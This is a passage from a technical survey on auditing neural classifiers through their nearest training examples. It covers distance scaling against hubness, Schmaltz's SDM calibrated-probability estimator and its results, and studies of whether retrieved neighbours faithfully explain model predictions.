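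Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the units of the activations if its covariance matrix is estimated from the whole database. It still grows with the number of dimensions, because the average squared distance from the overall mean equals that number. Unless the auditor divides distances by the square root of the number of dimensions, the typical distance from the mean would be about 79 for Schmaltz and Beam's smaller model and 111 for the larger one. The other three weaknesses of the softmax would remain.

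### Scaling by the neighbourhood

Local scaling adjusts each distance by how crowded the surroundings of the two points are. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, tested a version called NICDM. Applied to a query q and a stored vector v, it is

scaled distance = d(q, v) / √(μ_q μ_v)

where μ_q and μ_v are the average distances from q and v to their k nearest neighbours in the whole database. Suppose that μ_q is 2, exemplar A is at a distance of 2.0 with μ_A = 1, and exemplar B is at 2.2 with μ_B = 2.5. The scaled distances are 1.41 for A and 0.98 for B, so B becomes the nearest exemplar. A is close to many points, and a distance of 2.0 is nothing special for it, whereas 2.2 is unusually close for B.

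Scaling the distances also helps with distant queries. In the earlier example, let every exemplar have μ_v = 1, and let μ_q be the average of the four distances. If the softmax uses the scaled distances, the proximity of the true positive is 0.415 for the near query and 0.269 for the distant one, instead of 0.475 for both. The distant query no longer looks well supported. But a reviewer could not distinguish it from a query with four nearby exemplars at almost equal distances, which would also have a proximity close to 0.25.

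Schnitzer and colleagues also propose mutual proximity, which has nothing to do with the normalised proximity of 2020. It converts the distance between two points into the share of the database that lies further away from both of them:

MP(q, v) = (number of stored points j with d(q, j) > d(q, v) and d(v, j) > d(q, v)) / n

If 900 of 1,000 stored points are further from both the query and the exemplar than these two are from each other, their mutual proximity is 0.90. When a query is far from all the data, its mutual proximity to all four exemplars is practically zero, because hardly any stored points are further from an exemplar than the query is. An auditor can therefore recognise a distant query from the four values, but converting them into shares that add up to 1 would hide this.

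Schnitzer and colleagues tested both methods on 30 public datasets. Average hubness fell from 2.5 to 0.94 with NICDM and to 0.29 with mutual proximity. When they classified each case by its nearest neighbours, 34 of the 37 significant changes in accuracy occurred in the 13 datasets with hubness above 1.4, and none was a decrease. On a collection of tweets about musicians, accuracy with five neighbours rose from 26.6% to 53.0% with NICDM. Reducing hubness does not guarantee better neighbours, however. On film reviews, NICDM cut hubness from 4.07 to 1.22, but accuracy rose only from 75.7% to 76.0%.

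These text collections used word counts, and later results on neural vectors vary. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) tried a form of local scaling on one collection of newsgroup posts, then dropped it because it lowered the error rate in fewer cases than other corrections. For searches between text and images, *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that scaling methods work better than centring, which shifts the data so that hubs lose their central position.

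Exact mutual proximity needs the distances between all stored vectors, more than a billion pairs for the roughly 48,000 vectors in the 50-code database. Schnitzer and colleagues found that a random sample of 30 points per vector is enough if the distances follow a normal distribution. *MINER* (2026) prefers CSLS, which subtracts each point's average similarity to its k nearest neighbours and requires only a choice of k. But in a softmax over the four exemplars of one query, the query's own average is the same in every term and cancels out. CSLS could therefore correct for hubs among the exemplars, but the softmax still wouldn't show that a query is far from all four.

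### Pools of different sizes

None of these methods corrects for unequal pools. The direct solution is to draw at random the same number of vectors from each pool and measure the nearest distance in each sample. The reviewer can still read the closest note in the full pool, since the samples are used only to compare distances.

A less random version uses a more distant neighbour in the larger pool. If a code has 3,000 true positives and 100 false positives, the auditor compares the distance to the 30th-nearest true positive with the distance to the nearest false positive. Sun and colleagues' results support increasing the neighbour's rank, k, in proportion to the pool size, n. In their theoretical analysis, the distance cut-off is proportional to (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), where m is the number of dimensions in the vectors. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet training images, the best k fell from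 1,000 to 10, and the share of unfamiliar images that the method accepted rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%.

Equal pools are better for judging how closely the query resembles each kind of exemplar, while unequal pools also reflect how frequent each kind is, which can help predict whether the model is right. If similar text has produced 30 true positives for every false positive, that is a good reason to trust a new prediction, and equalising the pools discards that information. The frequency of true negatives is misleading in either case, because it depends on which vectors Schmaltz and Beam chose to store for other codes.

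Another option is to convert each distance into a quantile within its pool, which holds labelled cases of one kind, such as true positives. The auditor measures how far each case is from its nearest neighbour in the pool. The query's quantile is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the query's distance to its nearest case in the pool. For example, a distance of 4 is close for the true positives if 90% of them are more than 4 from their nearest neighbour, but far for the false positives if only 10% of them are.

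Quantiles are comparable across models and pool sizes, and a distant query has low quantiles in all four pools. If a pool is empty, the auditor can report that instead of inventing a distance. Quantiles are coarse for small pools, since 20 cases give steps of 5 percentage points. If the reference cases are training notes, which the network has already fitted, new notes will look too unusual, so the auditor should take the reference cases from a calibration set.

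The remedies compare as follows, assuming that the auditor reads mutual proximities and quantiles directly and applies the softmax to the rest:

| Remedy | Distant queries | Scale | Missing exemplars | Unequal pools | Hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit length | no | mostly | no | no | rarely |
| Mahalanobis distance | no | mostly | no | no | no |
| Local scaling | partly | yes | no | no | reduces them |
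| Mutual proximity | yes | yes | no | no | reduces them |
| Equal-sized pools | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Quantiles within each pool | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

An auditor could use local scaling to choose the exemplars and quantiles to judge how close they are. Schmaltz and Beam tested only the softmax, so it is unclear whether this combination would find more wrong codes in hospital notes.

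## From retrieved examples to a calibrated probability, 2021 to 2026

A reviewer can read the four exemplars, but their normalised proximities are not the probability that the prediction is right. From 2021, Schmaltz developed several ways to calculate that probability from a query's neighbours, beginning with a weighted vote among them. Schmaltz and Beam had also extended exemplar auditing to fact verification in 2020, with a model that retrieves evidence for a claim before judging it.

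### A vote among nearby training examples

Schmaltz introduced the vote in the journal version of the grammar work, and Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022), in *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations*, extended it to more than two classes. It estimates the model's raw score for class c on a query x as

score_c(x) ≈ β_c + Σ w_k [tanh(score_c(x_k)) + γ_c y_k]

where the sum runs over the K training examples nearest to the query, with K = 25 in their experiments. Each example contributes the model's own score for it, which the tanh function squeezes into the range from −1 to 1, and its recorded label y_k, which is 1 if the example belongs to class c and −1 if it does not. The weights depend on the distances d_k:

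w_k = exp(−d_k / η) / Σ exp(−d_j / η)

If the temperature η is 1, this is the formula for normalised proximity, applied to the 25 nearest examples of any kind. Each class has its own β and γ, but all classes share η, so a two-class task has five parameters.

For the four invented notes, the weights at η = 1 are the proximities from 2020. Suppose that β is 0, γ is 0.5, and the model's raw scores for code 401.9 on the four notes are 2, 1, −1 and −2:

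| Note | Outcome | Weight | tanh of score | 0.5 × label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true positive | 0.602 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.881 |
| B | false positive | 0.335 | 0.76 | −0.5 | 0.088 |
| C | false negative | 0.045 | −0.76 | 0.5 | −0.012 |
| D | true negative | 0.017 | −0.96 | −0.5 | −0.025 |

The contributions add up to 0.932, so the vote favours the code. Note B, the false positive, counts weakly in favour because the model's prediction outweighs the label. If γ were above 1, the label would always outweigh the prediction, and note B would count against the code.

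Schmaltz and Rasooly fit the vote's parameters to reproduce the network's output on data kept out of training, ignoring the true labels of those data. Fitting to the true labels would produce a second classifier, perhaps a better one, that would not describe the first. The vote was about as accurate as the network. On two sets of proteins, for example, it scored 77% and 71%, compared with 77% and 70% for the network.

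In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, Schmaltz (2025) explains that the network tends to be unreliable when it disagrees with the neighbours' vote. Much of this is simple arithmetic in a yes-or-no task, where exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. If they are equally accurate overall, each is right in half of the disagreements, even if that accuracy is 93%. The same would be true of any second classifier with equal accuracy, so the disagreement is a useful warning whether or not the neighbours influenced the network.

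### Consecutive matches and distance bands

A vote that agrees with the network can still be narrow or come from distant examples, so Schmaltz and Rasooly recorded two more facts about each query. The first, q, is the number of neighbours, counting outward from the nearest, before the first one that the network predicted incorrectly or whose predicted class differs from the query's. (This q is not the query vector in the distance formulas.) For a query predicted positive, if the three nearest notes are true positives and the fourth is a false positive, q is 3 regardless of the fifth. The second fact is the distance from the query to the nearest training example.

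Their protein task was to predict whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a strand or neither. On the validation data, the vote's accuracy was:

| Distance to nearest training example | q = 0 | q = 25 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 60% | 96% | 82% |
| At or above the median | 56% | 94% | 70% |
| Any | 57% | 96% | 76% |

The number of matches separates reliable from unreliable predictions far better than distance does. Distant cases were less accurate mainly because only about 16% of them had 25 matches, compared with 35% of near cases. Distance still mattered for some classes. Among amino acids in neither a helix nor a strand, accuracy at q = 25 fell from 94% for near cases to 87% for distant ones.

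Schmaltz and Rasooly turn these two facts into a probability by comparing each query with calibration cases that have the same q and a similar nearest distance. Distances count as similar if they are within one standard deviation of the query's distance. The standard deviation is calculated from the distances of correctly predicted calibration cases that have at least one match. If the query has q = 25 and a distance of 40, and the standard deviation is 5, it is compared with calibration cases that have q = 25 and distances between 35 and 45. The share of correct predictions among these cases estimates the probability that the query's prediction is correct. Unlike normalised proximity, this estimate depends on how far away the training data are.

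The calculation also allows for bands with few cases. It adds the query to the band twice, once as a correct prediction and once as an incorrect one, and uses the lower of the two results. With 95 correct predictions among 99 calibration cases of the same predicted class, the lower result is 95 out of 100. With 5 correct out of 5, it is 5 out of 6, or 0.83, which is below the 0.90 that Schmaltz and Rasooly require. In an empty band it is 0, so the method rejects the prediction. The method also gives the query more weight if it does not resemble the cases in its band, which lowers the result further. Before this calculation, a separate filter removes predictions for which another label remains plausible.

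On 4,750 texts that differed from the training data, the vote judged sentiment with 79% accuracy. The full method accepted 29% of the texts and was right on 95% of those. APS, an established conformal method, uses calibration data to list the plausible labels for each case. It listed only one label, which counts as accepting the text, for 61% of the texts and was right on 86% of those. On grammatical errors in shifted text, the vote's overall accuracy was 93%, but only because most words were correct, and it recognised just 27% of the errors. The full method accepted only 5% of the words and recognised 92% of the errors among them. The errors among the accepted words made up less than 1% of the test set.

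Schmaltz and Rasooly describe the method as well calibrated across their tasks. On the smaller protein set, accuracy among accepted cases was 93% overall but slightly below the target for strands (87%) and the "neither" class (89%). The formal guarantee also assumes that calibration cases and new cases within a band are independent draws from the same distribution, which an auditor cannot check without new labels.

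### Similarity, distance and magnitude

In 2025 Schmaltz dropped the explicit vote, which needs a separate training step, and built q and the distance directly into the network's output, creating the Similarity-Distance-Magnitude (SDM) activation. Schmaltz published the main paper on it in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

The method starts with a language model whose parameters stay fixed. A small added network, the adaptor, compresses the model's internal activations for a text into an exemplar vector of 1,000 numbers and computes a raw score for each class. Three quantities then determine the output:

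- Similarity, q, is the count of consecutive matches, now without the upper limit of 25.
- Distance, d, expresses the distance to the nearest training example as a number between 0 and 1.
- Magnitude is the raw score of the predicted class, as in an ordinary softmax.

To compute d, Schmaltz measures the distance from each calibration case to its nearest training example, leaving out cases with q = 0, and groups these distances by true class. For each class, the method finds the share of calibration distances that are larger than the query's, and d is the smallest of these shares. For example, if 90% of the calibration notes with code 401.9 and 80% of those without it have a larger distance than the query, d is 0.80. The smallest share is the cautious choice because the query's true class is unknown. If the query's distance is larger than every calibration distance, d is 0.

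The output for class i is

SDM_i = (2 + q)^(d × z_i) / Σ (2 + q)^(d × z_c)

where z_i is the raw score and the sum runs over all classes. An ordinary softmax has the constant e, about 2.72, in place of 2 + q, and no d. In a task with two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, it gives 0.88. With q = 10 and d = 0.8, the first term becomes 12^(0.8 × 2), or about 53.3, and the second is 12^0, or 1. The probability is therefore 53.3 / 54.3, or about 0.98. The same raw scores produce very different results for other neighbourhoods:

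| Neighbourhood | q | d | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, neighbours ignored | – | – | 0.88 |
| Ten matches at an ordinary distance | 10 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| No match at the same distance | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| A hundred matches, but unusually far away | 100 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Farther away than any calibration case | any | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row describes what should happen to the COVID-19 note in a database from 2010. If its nearest training note is farther away than any distance in the calibration set, the probability is 0.50, no matter how much its neighbours agree. As long as d is above 0, q and d change only the confidence, not the predicted class.

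Schmaltz trains the adaptor with an ordinary softmax for the first pass through the data, then recalculates q and d for every training example after each pass. Schmaltz repeats this procedure ten times with different random splits into training and calibration data, and keeps the version that does best on its calibration set. The cut-offs for accepting predictions later come from the same calibration set, so they are based on data already used to choose the version.

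Large raw scores can produce a high SDM probability even without any matches. For example, scores of 6 and 0 with q = 0 and d = 0.8 give a probability of about 0.97. Schmaltz therefore requires more than a high probability to accept a prediction.

### Choosing which predictions to accept

The complete method, the SDM estimator, accepts a prediction only if it falls into a high-reliability region. To define the region, Schmaltz first combines the three quantities into one number:

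q′ = the smaller of q and (2 + q)^p

where p is the SDM probability of the predicted class. For the query with ten matches and a probability of 0.98, q′ is 10. If its probability were 0.50, q′ would be √12, or about 3.5. A query without matches always has a q′ of 0.

For a target accuracy of 95%, the search for the region has four steps:

1. Compute q′ for every calibration case and discard those with a value of 0.
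2. Starting with the lowest remaining value as a cut-off, keep the calibration cases whose q′ is at least that high.
3. For each true class, find the SDM probability of that class that 95% of the remaining cases reach or exceed.
4. If this probability is at least 0.95 for every class, stop. Otherwise, raise the cut-off and repeat.

The method accepts a new prediction if its q′ reaches the final cut-off and its SDM probability reaches the threshold for the predicted class, and rejects it otherwise. If no cut-off satisfies the last step, the method rejects all predictions, which means the model is too weak or the data too sparse for a 95% target.

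These cut-offs can be high. In the first experiment below, the cut-off for the smaller language model was 52.2. Since q′ cannot exceed q, every accepted prediction needed at least 53 consecutive matches. In a harder task, the cut-off was 95.

Schmaltz recommends a further correction for practical use, although the published experiments leave it out. It lowers d by

ε = √[ln(2 / (1 − α)) / 2n]

where α is the target and n estimates how many calibration cases are comparable to the query. The estimate counts, for each class, the calibration cases whose q′ is no higher than the query's, and takes the smallest count. With α = 0.95 and n = 100, ε is about 0.14. The query with ten matches and d = 0.8 would then have a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.98.

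### Results on unfamiliar text

Schmaltz tested the estimator with two open language models, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct (2024, 3.8 billion parameters) and Mixtral 8x7B (2023, 47 billion parameters). The first task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 18,000 reviews for training and calibration and 1,583 for testing. Schmaltz also tested these classifiers on 4,750 social media posts, which are shorter and cover other topics. The second task was to classify statements as true or false. The 6,000 statements for training and calibration came from templates, while a language model wrote the 245 test statements and people checked them.

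All methods had a target of 95%. The simplest baseline accepts a prediction if its softmax probability is at least 0.95. Temperature scaling adjusts how sharp the probabilities are by a single number, chosen on the calibration set. The Bayesian last layer treats the final parameters as uncertain. The results for Phi-3.5, with accuracy among accepted predictions first and the share of rejected cases second, were:

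| Method | Film reviews | Social media posts | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's own softmax | 93%, 2% | 78%, 4% | 84%, 3% |
| Adaptor with softmax | 99%, 16% | 85%, 91% | 87%, 59% |
| Adaptor with temperature scaling | 99%, 17% | 87%, 93% | 88%, 64% |
| Adaptor with APS | 98%, 10% | 68%, 68% | 79%, 48% |
| Bayesian last layer | 99%, 18% | 94%, 93% | 88%, 62% |
| SDM estimator | 99%, 32% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 88% |

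On film reviews, the SDM estimator was as accurate as the methods with an ordinary adaptor but rejected about twice as many reviews. On the unfamiliar texts, it was the only method to reach the target, but it did so by rejecting all but about 50 of the 4,750 posts. Without any rejection, the SDM adaptor judged 88% of the posts correctly, so the estimator rejected some 4,100 correct predictions.

The perfect scores rest on few cases. On the statements, the estimator accepted about 29 predictions, all of them correct, but a true accuracy of 90% would still be compatible with that result. None of the accepted predictions was "false", so the accepted set would not have helped a user looking for false statements.

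The results for Mixtral were less clear-cut. The SDM estimator accepted about 2% of the posts and was right on 95% of those, while the Bayesian last layer accepted about 12% and was right on 96%. But Schmaltz also requires the target accuracy for each class, and only 79% of the Bayesian method's accepted "negative" predictions were correct. A plain cut-off of 0.95 on the SDM probability did better than either method, accepting 8% of the posts with 97% accuracy and meeting the target for both classes. In this test, the high-reliability region reduced the number of posts accepted without improving accuracy.

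On the statements, the search found no region for Mixtral at a target of 95%, so the estimator rejected every prediction. At a target of 94%, it accepted about 19% of the predictions, and 96% of those were correct. Only 80% of the accepted "false" predictions were correct, but there were only about ten of them.

Schmaltz also shuffled the words of the test texts to create very unusual inputs. Phi-3.5's own softmax accepted 95% of the shuffled film reviews with an accuracy of 60%, while the SDM estimator accepted fewer than 1%. The ordinary adaptor with a softmax cut-off accepted about a quarter and classified 97% of those correctly, because single words often reveal whether a review is positive. Rejecting unfamiliar texts is safer, but a rejected prediction is not necessarily wrong.

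### SDM compared with the four exemplars

SDM gives a reviewer a probability that takes absolute distance into account, unlike the four-way softmax. Because d is a quantile, it can also be compared across models. SDM searches all training examples together, so it needs no invented distance for an empty pool.

But q no longer distinguishes the ways a neighbour can fail to match. It is 0 whether the nearest note is a false positive or a true negative, although a reviewer would ask different questions in each case. The count also stops at the first mismatch, so a note whose nearest neighbour is a false positive and whose next fifty are true positives has the same q as a note whose nearest fifty-one neighbours are all false positives.

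This makes q sensitive to a single bad label. If each neighbour independently had a 1% chance of carrying a wrong label, a run of 53 otherwise matching neighbours would remain unbroken 59% of the time, falling to 7% if the chance were 5%. A false-positive hub could also set q to 0 for many unrelated queries. For rare codes, q is limited further because it cannot exceed the number of training notes on which the model correctly predicted the code. With a cut-off of 52.2, the estimator could never accept a code that has only 40 true positives. Schmaltz assumes classes of roughly equal size, but few hospital codes would meet that assumption.

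The exemplars are also less specific. In these experiments each text has a single vector, so the search returns a whole training text, whereas Schmaltz and Beam's audit marks a word. The lost detail matters little for a one-sentence statement but a great deal for a 2,500-word hospital note. Schmaltz suggests that pooling over word positions could restore it, though this would require much more storage for long texts.

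An auditor could use both methods. SDM could select the predictions that need a person's attention, and the reviewer could then read the nearest exemplar of each of the four kinds. Users can add labelled examples to an SDM database after training, as in the grammar experiments. If a hospital added coded COVID-19 notes, d would rise for later notes about the disease, and q would rise too if the model had predicted the added notes correctly. The predicted codes would stay the same until someone retrained the model.

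Medical coding allows several codes per note, while SDM chooses one class per input. To work around this, Schmaltz proposes that a language model read the input together with another model's output and judge whether the output is correct. For a hospital note, the language model would judge whether code 401.9 belongs to it, and the SDM estimator would accept or reject that answer. Schmaltz also proposes SDM language models, which have this check built in and can respond to a low probability by searching for more information, using more computation or asking a person. For commercial models whose activations are unavailable, an open model can process the output instead.

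If the only change is that a new hospital sends more unfamiliar notes, the estimator rejects more of them, and accuracy on the accepted notes need not fall. But the estimator has no protection against a change in the relation between text and label. If coders started using a different code for the same wording, new notes would still lie close to the old ones, with high q and d, and the estimator would accept the outdated code with high confidence.

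Schmaltz works at Reexpress AI, which publishes the SDM software, and has a commercial interest in the method. All the results in this section come from Schmaltz, alone or with Rasooly, so none are independent replications. The code and both language models are public, so others can try to replicate the results. None of the experiments used clinical data, so they do not show how many correct codes the estimator would reject in hospital notes, where labels are noisier and most codes are rare.

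## Whether the nearest examples show why the model decided

Schmaltz and Beam's results give some support to the claim that the nearest examples help predict whether the model is right. This claim is easy to confuse with another, that the nearest examples show why the model made the prediction. The results are no evidence for the second claim, because something can be a good indicator of an error without helping to cause it.

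The second claim concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) divides faithfulness into two conditions. Agreement requires the explanation to predict, within some tolerance, what happens when a researcher intervenes. Validity requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model's training covered. If the word "htn" explains a prediction of code 401.9, deleting it should lower the score about as much as the explanation implies. But if the model never saw notes with deleted words in training, the score might fall only because the gap is unfamiliar.

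A reviewer can't use a retrieved training note and its distance to predict the effect of deleting anything. The reviewer has to explain the model's decision themselves, usually by looking for what the retrieved note has in common with the note being checked.

### Distance and the decision boundary

The weights in a network's final layer make some directions of the vector affect the score strongly and others hardly at all, while Euclidean distance counts them all equally. Imagine a network with two numbers per vector, h₁ and h₂, whose score for code 401.9 is

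score = 4 × h₁ + 0 × h₂ − 4

The model predicts the code if h₁ is above 1, whatever the value of h₂. Here are a query and two invented training notes:

| | Vector | Score | Distance from query | Distance after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1.2, 3.0) | 0.8 | – | – |
| Note E | (0.8, 3.1) | −0.8 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| Note F | (1.2, 6.0) | 0.8 | 3.00 | 0 |

Note E is nearest to the query, but it lies across the decision boundary, so the model does not predict the code for it. Note F is seven times as far from the query, but the final layer computes the same score for both from the same value of h₁.

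Note E is more useful than note F for judging reliability. The query is only 0.2 from the boundary (its score of 0.8 divided by 4, the length of the weight vector), so a small change in h₁ would reverse the prediction. Note F is more useful for understanding the prediction. In the test with all codes, about a fifth of the predictions on hospital notes had a nearest exemplar like note E.

Multi-label models have a further problem. In Schmaltz and Beam's network, the codes use the same filter values, but each code has its own final weights. If "intubated" is the highest-scoring word for two codes, its distance to any stored vector is therefore the same for both, even if the two scores depend on different filters.

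An auditor could multiply each number by its weight before measuring distances, as in the last column, which makes note F the nearest. This would require a separate search space for every code, and it would discard h₂. Weighting can also make distance a worse guide to whether to trust a prediction, even when it helps explain the prediction. The COVID-19 note, for example, might differ from older notes mainly in directions that have little weight in the final layer, so the weighted search could make it look familiar.

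### Randomised models and merged classes

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 measures for choosing the most relevant training example on six datasets of images, texts and tables. They used three tests as minimum requirements, so failing one counts against a measure, but passing all three does not prove it is faithful.

The model randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for another type of explanation, checks whether the neighbours depend on the model at all. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the training examples by their relevance to a query, once with the trained network and once with one that had random parameters. A good relevance measure should produce two almost unrelated rankings.

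Hanawa and colleagues designed the other two tests themselves. In the identical class test, the top training example must belong to the class that the model predicts for the query. For the identical subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, so cats and trucks might both become class A, and frogs and aeroplanes class B. They trained a new network to separate A from B, then checked whether the top example for a cat was another cat. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) points out that a method that picks examples at random would pass about 1 time in C, where C is the number of equally common classes. With ten original classes, that is 10%.

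These are the average success rates for six of the measures:

| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Euclidean distance, all hidden layers | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
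| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Exemplar audits most resemble the second row. Distances in the last hidden layer depended on the model and usually found an example of the right class. But they were no better than distances between raw inputs at finding the right subclass, probably because a network that only has to separate A from B can do so without distinguishing cats from trucks. For the same reason, if a new patient has taken an overdose, the nearest true positive for mechanical ventilation could be a patient with pneumonia.

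The cosine similarity of gradients did best, but part of its success in the class test is built in. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that it equals

cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

where x and x′ are the two inputs, and r and r′ are the residuals, the model's probabilities minus the labels. With two classes, cos(r, r′) is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. An example from the other class can therefore rank highly only if its input points in roughly the opposite direction. Labels don't help to find the right subclass, and there the residuals alone did about as well as chance, so the gradient must also contain other useful information.

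Influence functions did badly because a few training examples had extremely large gradients. Their scores are dot products, which grow with the length of the vectors. For a query vector of length 1, a training vector of length 1 in the same direction scores 1, while one of length 20 with a cosine similarity of 0.1 scores 2. The same few examples therefore ranked first for many queries, regardless of class.

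This does not make influence functions less faithful. Hanawa and colleagues intended the two class tests to measure plausibility, or whether an explanation is likely to convince a user. In Koh and Liang's experiment, pictures of dogs helped a network recognise a fish. A method that correctly reported this would fail the identical class test. Only the randomisation test concerns faithfulness, and a measure that ranks note E above note F could easily pass it.

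### Similarity compared with influence

Removing the retrieved examples and training the model again is a more direct test of whether they matter. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, did this with BERT models for two tasks. One was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and the other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 50 test cases, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest. They then measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell:

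| Examples removed | Sentiment, 50 | Sentiment, 500 | Inference, 50 | Inference, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Nearest by cosine similarity | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Highest by influence function | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Highest by representer value | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

In sentiment classification, removing the 500 nearest training examples affected predictions as much as removing the 500 most influential ones. But removing the 50 nearest by Euclidean distance had no more effect than removing 50 at random. Schmaltz and Beam's audit shows a reviewer only four examples, and the model would probably have made the same prediction without any of them.

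The results for 500 examples may also overstate the importance of closeness. Most of the nearest examples probably have the same label as the query, so removing them also makes that label rarer in the training data. Comparing these results with those from removing 500 random examples of the same label would separate the two effects.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether the methods could reveal a known cause of mistakes. Models often wrongly conclude that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. For these mistakes, the average word overlap within the top-ranked training pair was 0.56 by Euclidean distance, 0.43 by influence function and 0.40 for random pairs. Similarity therefore retrieved training examples with the misleading feature. But a reviewer reading a single pair with an overlap of 0.56 would hardly notice anything unusual, because the difference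 from random pairs is an average over many cases.

Similarity is also far faster to compute. Computing the influences for one sentiment prediction over BERT's top five layers took about five minutes, compared with less than 0.0001 seconds for similarity.

Later work on larger language models has not shown a clear advantage for influence functions. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that similarity between internal representations was better than influence functions at finding training data of the query's class. Models fine-tuned on data selected by similarity also did better on the emotion and grammar datasets, while all methods did about equally well on the third dataset, of mathematical questions. These results show that similarity can select useful training data, but not that it explains individual outputs.

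The two approaches also rank training examples very differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. The rankings from gradient methods and embedding methods were almost uncorrelated.

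Schoenegger and Roth then ran an easier test, in which a simple classifier used one method's scores for two training documents to predict which document another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only if one used shared words and the other used text embeddings. A reviewer who sees the nearest documents by internal state therefore learns little about which documents a gradient method would select.

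When Schoenegger and Roth read some of the retrieved documents, they found that methods based on gradients, internal states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cut-off date. The topics are unrelated, but both kinds of document teach a model how to respond rather than how to solve a task. A reviewer who looks for a shared topic would misread such a match.

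Low agreement does not show which method is wrong, and influence functions are not a gold standard. They assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. Even the exact effect of removing an example can change with the randomness of retraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore tested influence functions on properties they could remove from the training data, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences containing the property, to check that the first model had learned it from those sentences. Then they checked whether those sentences were among the most influential examples.

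The influential examples were relevant on average, but some did not contain the property itself. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. So if an exemplar audit and an influence function disagree, the auditor can't assume the influence function has found the real reason.

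### Letting the neighbours decide

One way to avoid the problem is to replace the network's prediction with one computed from the neighbours. The neighbours then explain the prediction because they determine it, as in Card and colleagues' classifier, but without training a special network. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2024) train a network in the usual way, extract the vectors from the layer before the output, and classify them with a simple method. With k nearest neighbours, the prediction is the majority label among the k closest training examples, and a reviewer can read all k of them.

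Su and colleagues tested this on 9,900 statements that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, and on about 569,000 pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other. The table gives the accuracy of each original network and the change in per cent when nearest neighbours replaced its final layer:

| Network | Toxic statements, original | Change | Sentence pairs, original | Change |
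|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.85 | +0.74 | 90.28 | +0.11 |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.77 | +0.96 | 91.75 | −0.77 |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.38 | 0.00 | 90.85 | −0.62 |

Accuracy falls slightly or not at all. Decision trees and a version with only two or three clusters also came close to the original networks in most comparisons.

However, two equally accurate classifiers can make different decisions. With DeBERTa, the neighbours had about 5% higher precision on toxic statements than the network and almost 6% lower recall, so they flagged fewer statements. Two classifiers that are each wrong in about 17% of cases could disagree on up to about a third of all cases. Su and colleagues state that their explanations apply to the wrapper, not the original network. If a hospital used the network's codes but showed the wrapper's neighbours, it would be explaining a decision it did not use.

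Even when a prediction is based on neighbours, the closest few may not determine it, and a complete explanation can be too long to read. Card and colleagues' results showed that a short list of neighbours can point to a different label. Using only five neighbours to make the prediction would solve this but might lower accuracy. Su and colleagues also searched for training examples whose removal would change a decision. For nearest neighbours, they always found such a set, but its median size was 211 for the toxic statements, out of roughly 6,900 in the training set.

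The guarantee also covers only the last step. The vote fully explains how the neighbours' labels became a prediction, but not why the network placed those examples near the query. The reason could be a shared ward heading, even if the reviewer notices only "htn".

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) show that the accuracy of nearest-neighbour predictions depends heavily on the choice of layer. They applied nearest neighbours separately to each of the 20 convolutional layers of an image network. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the middle layers gave the highest accuracy, often above the original network's. On CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, accuracy at layers 16 and 19 matched the network's but dropped sharply at layer 15.

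The explanations also changed with the layer. For a picture of a blue car, the first layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures, the middle layers retrieved cars with a similar front, and the last layers retrieved vehicles in general. If layer 16 makes the decision, its neighbours are the right ones to show, but the original network uses all the layers in turn, so no single set of neighbours is the right one.

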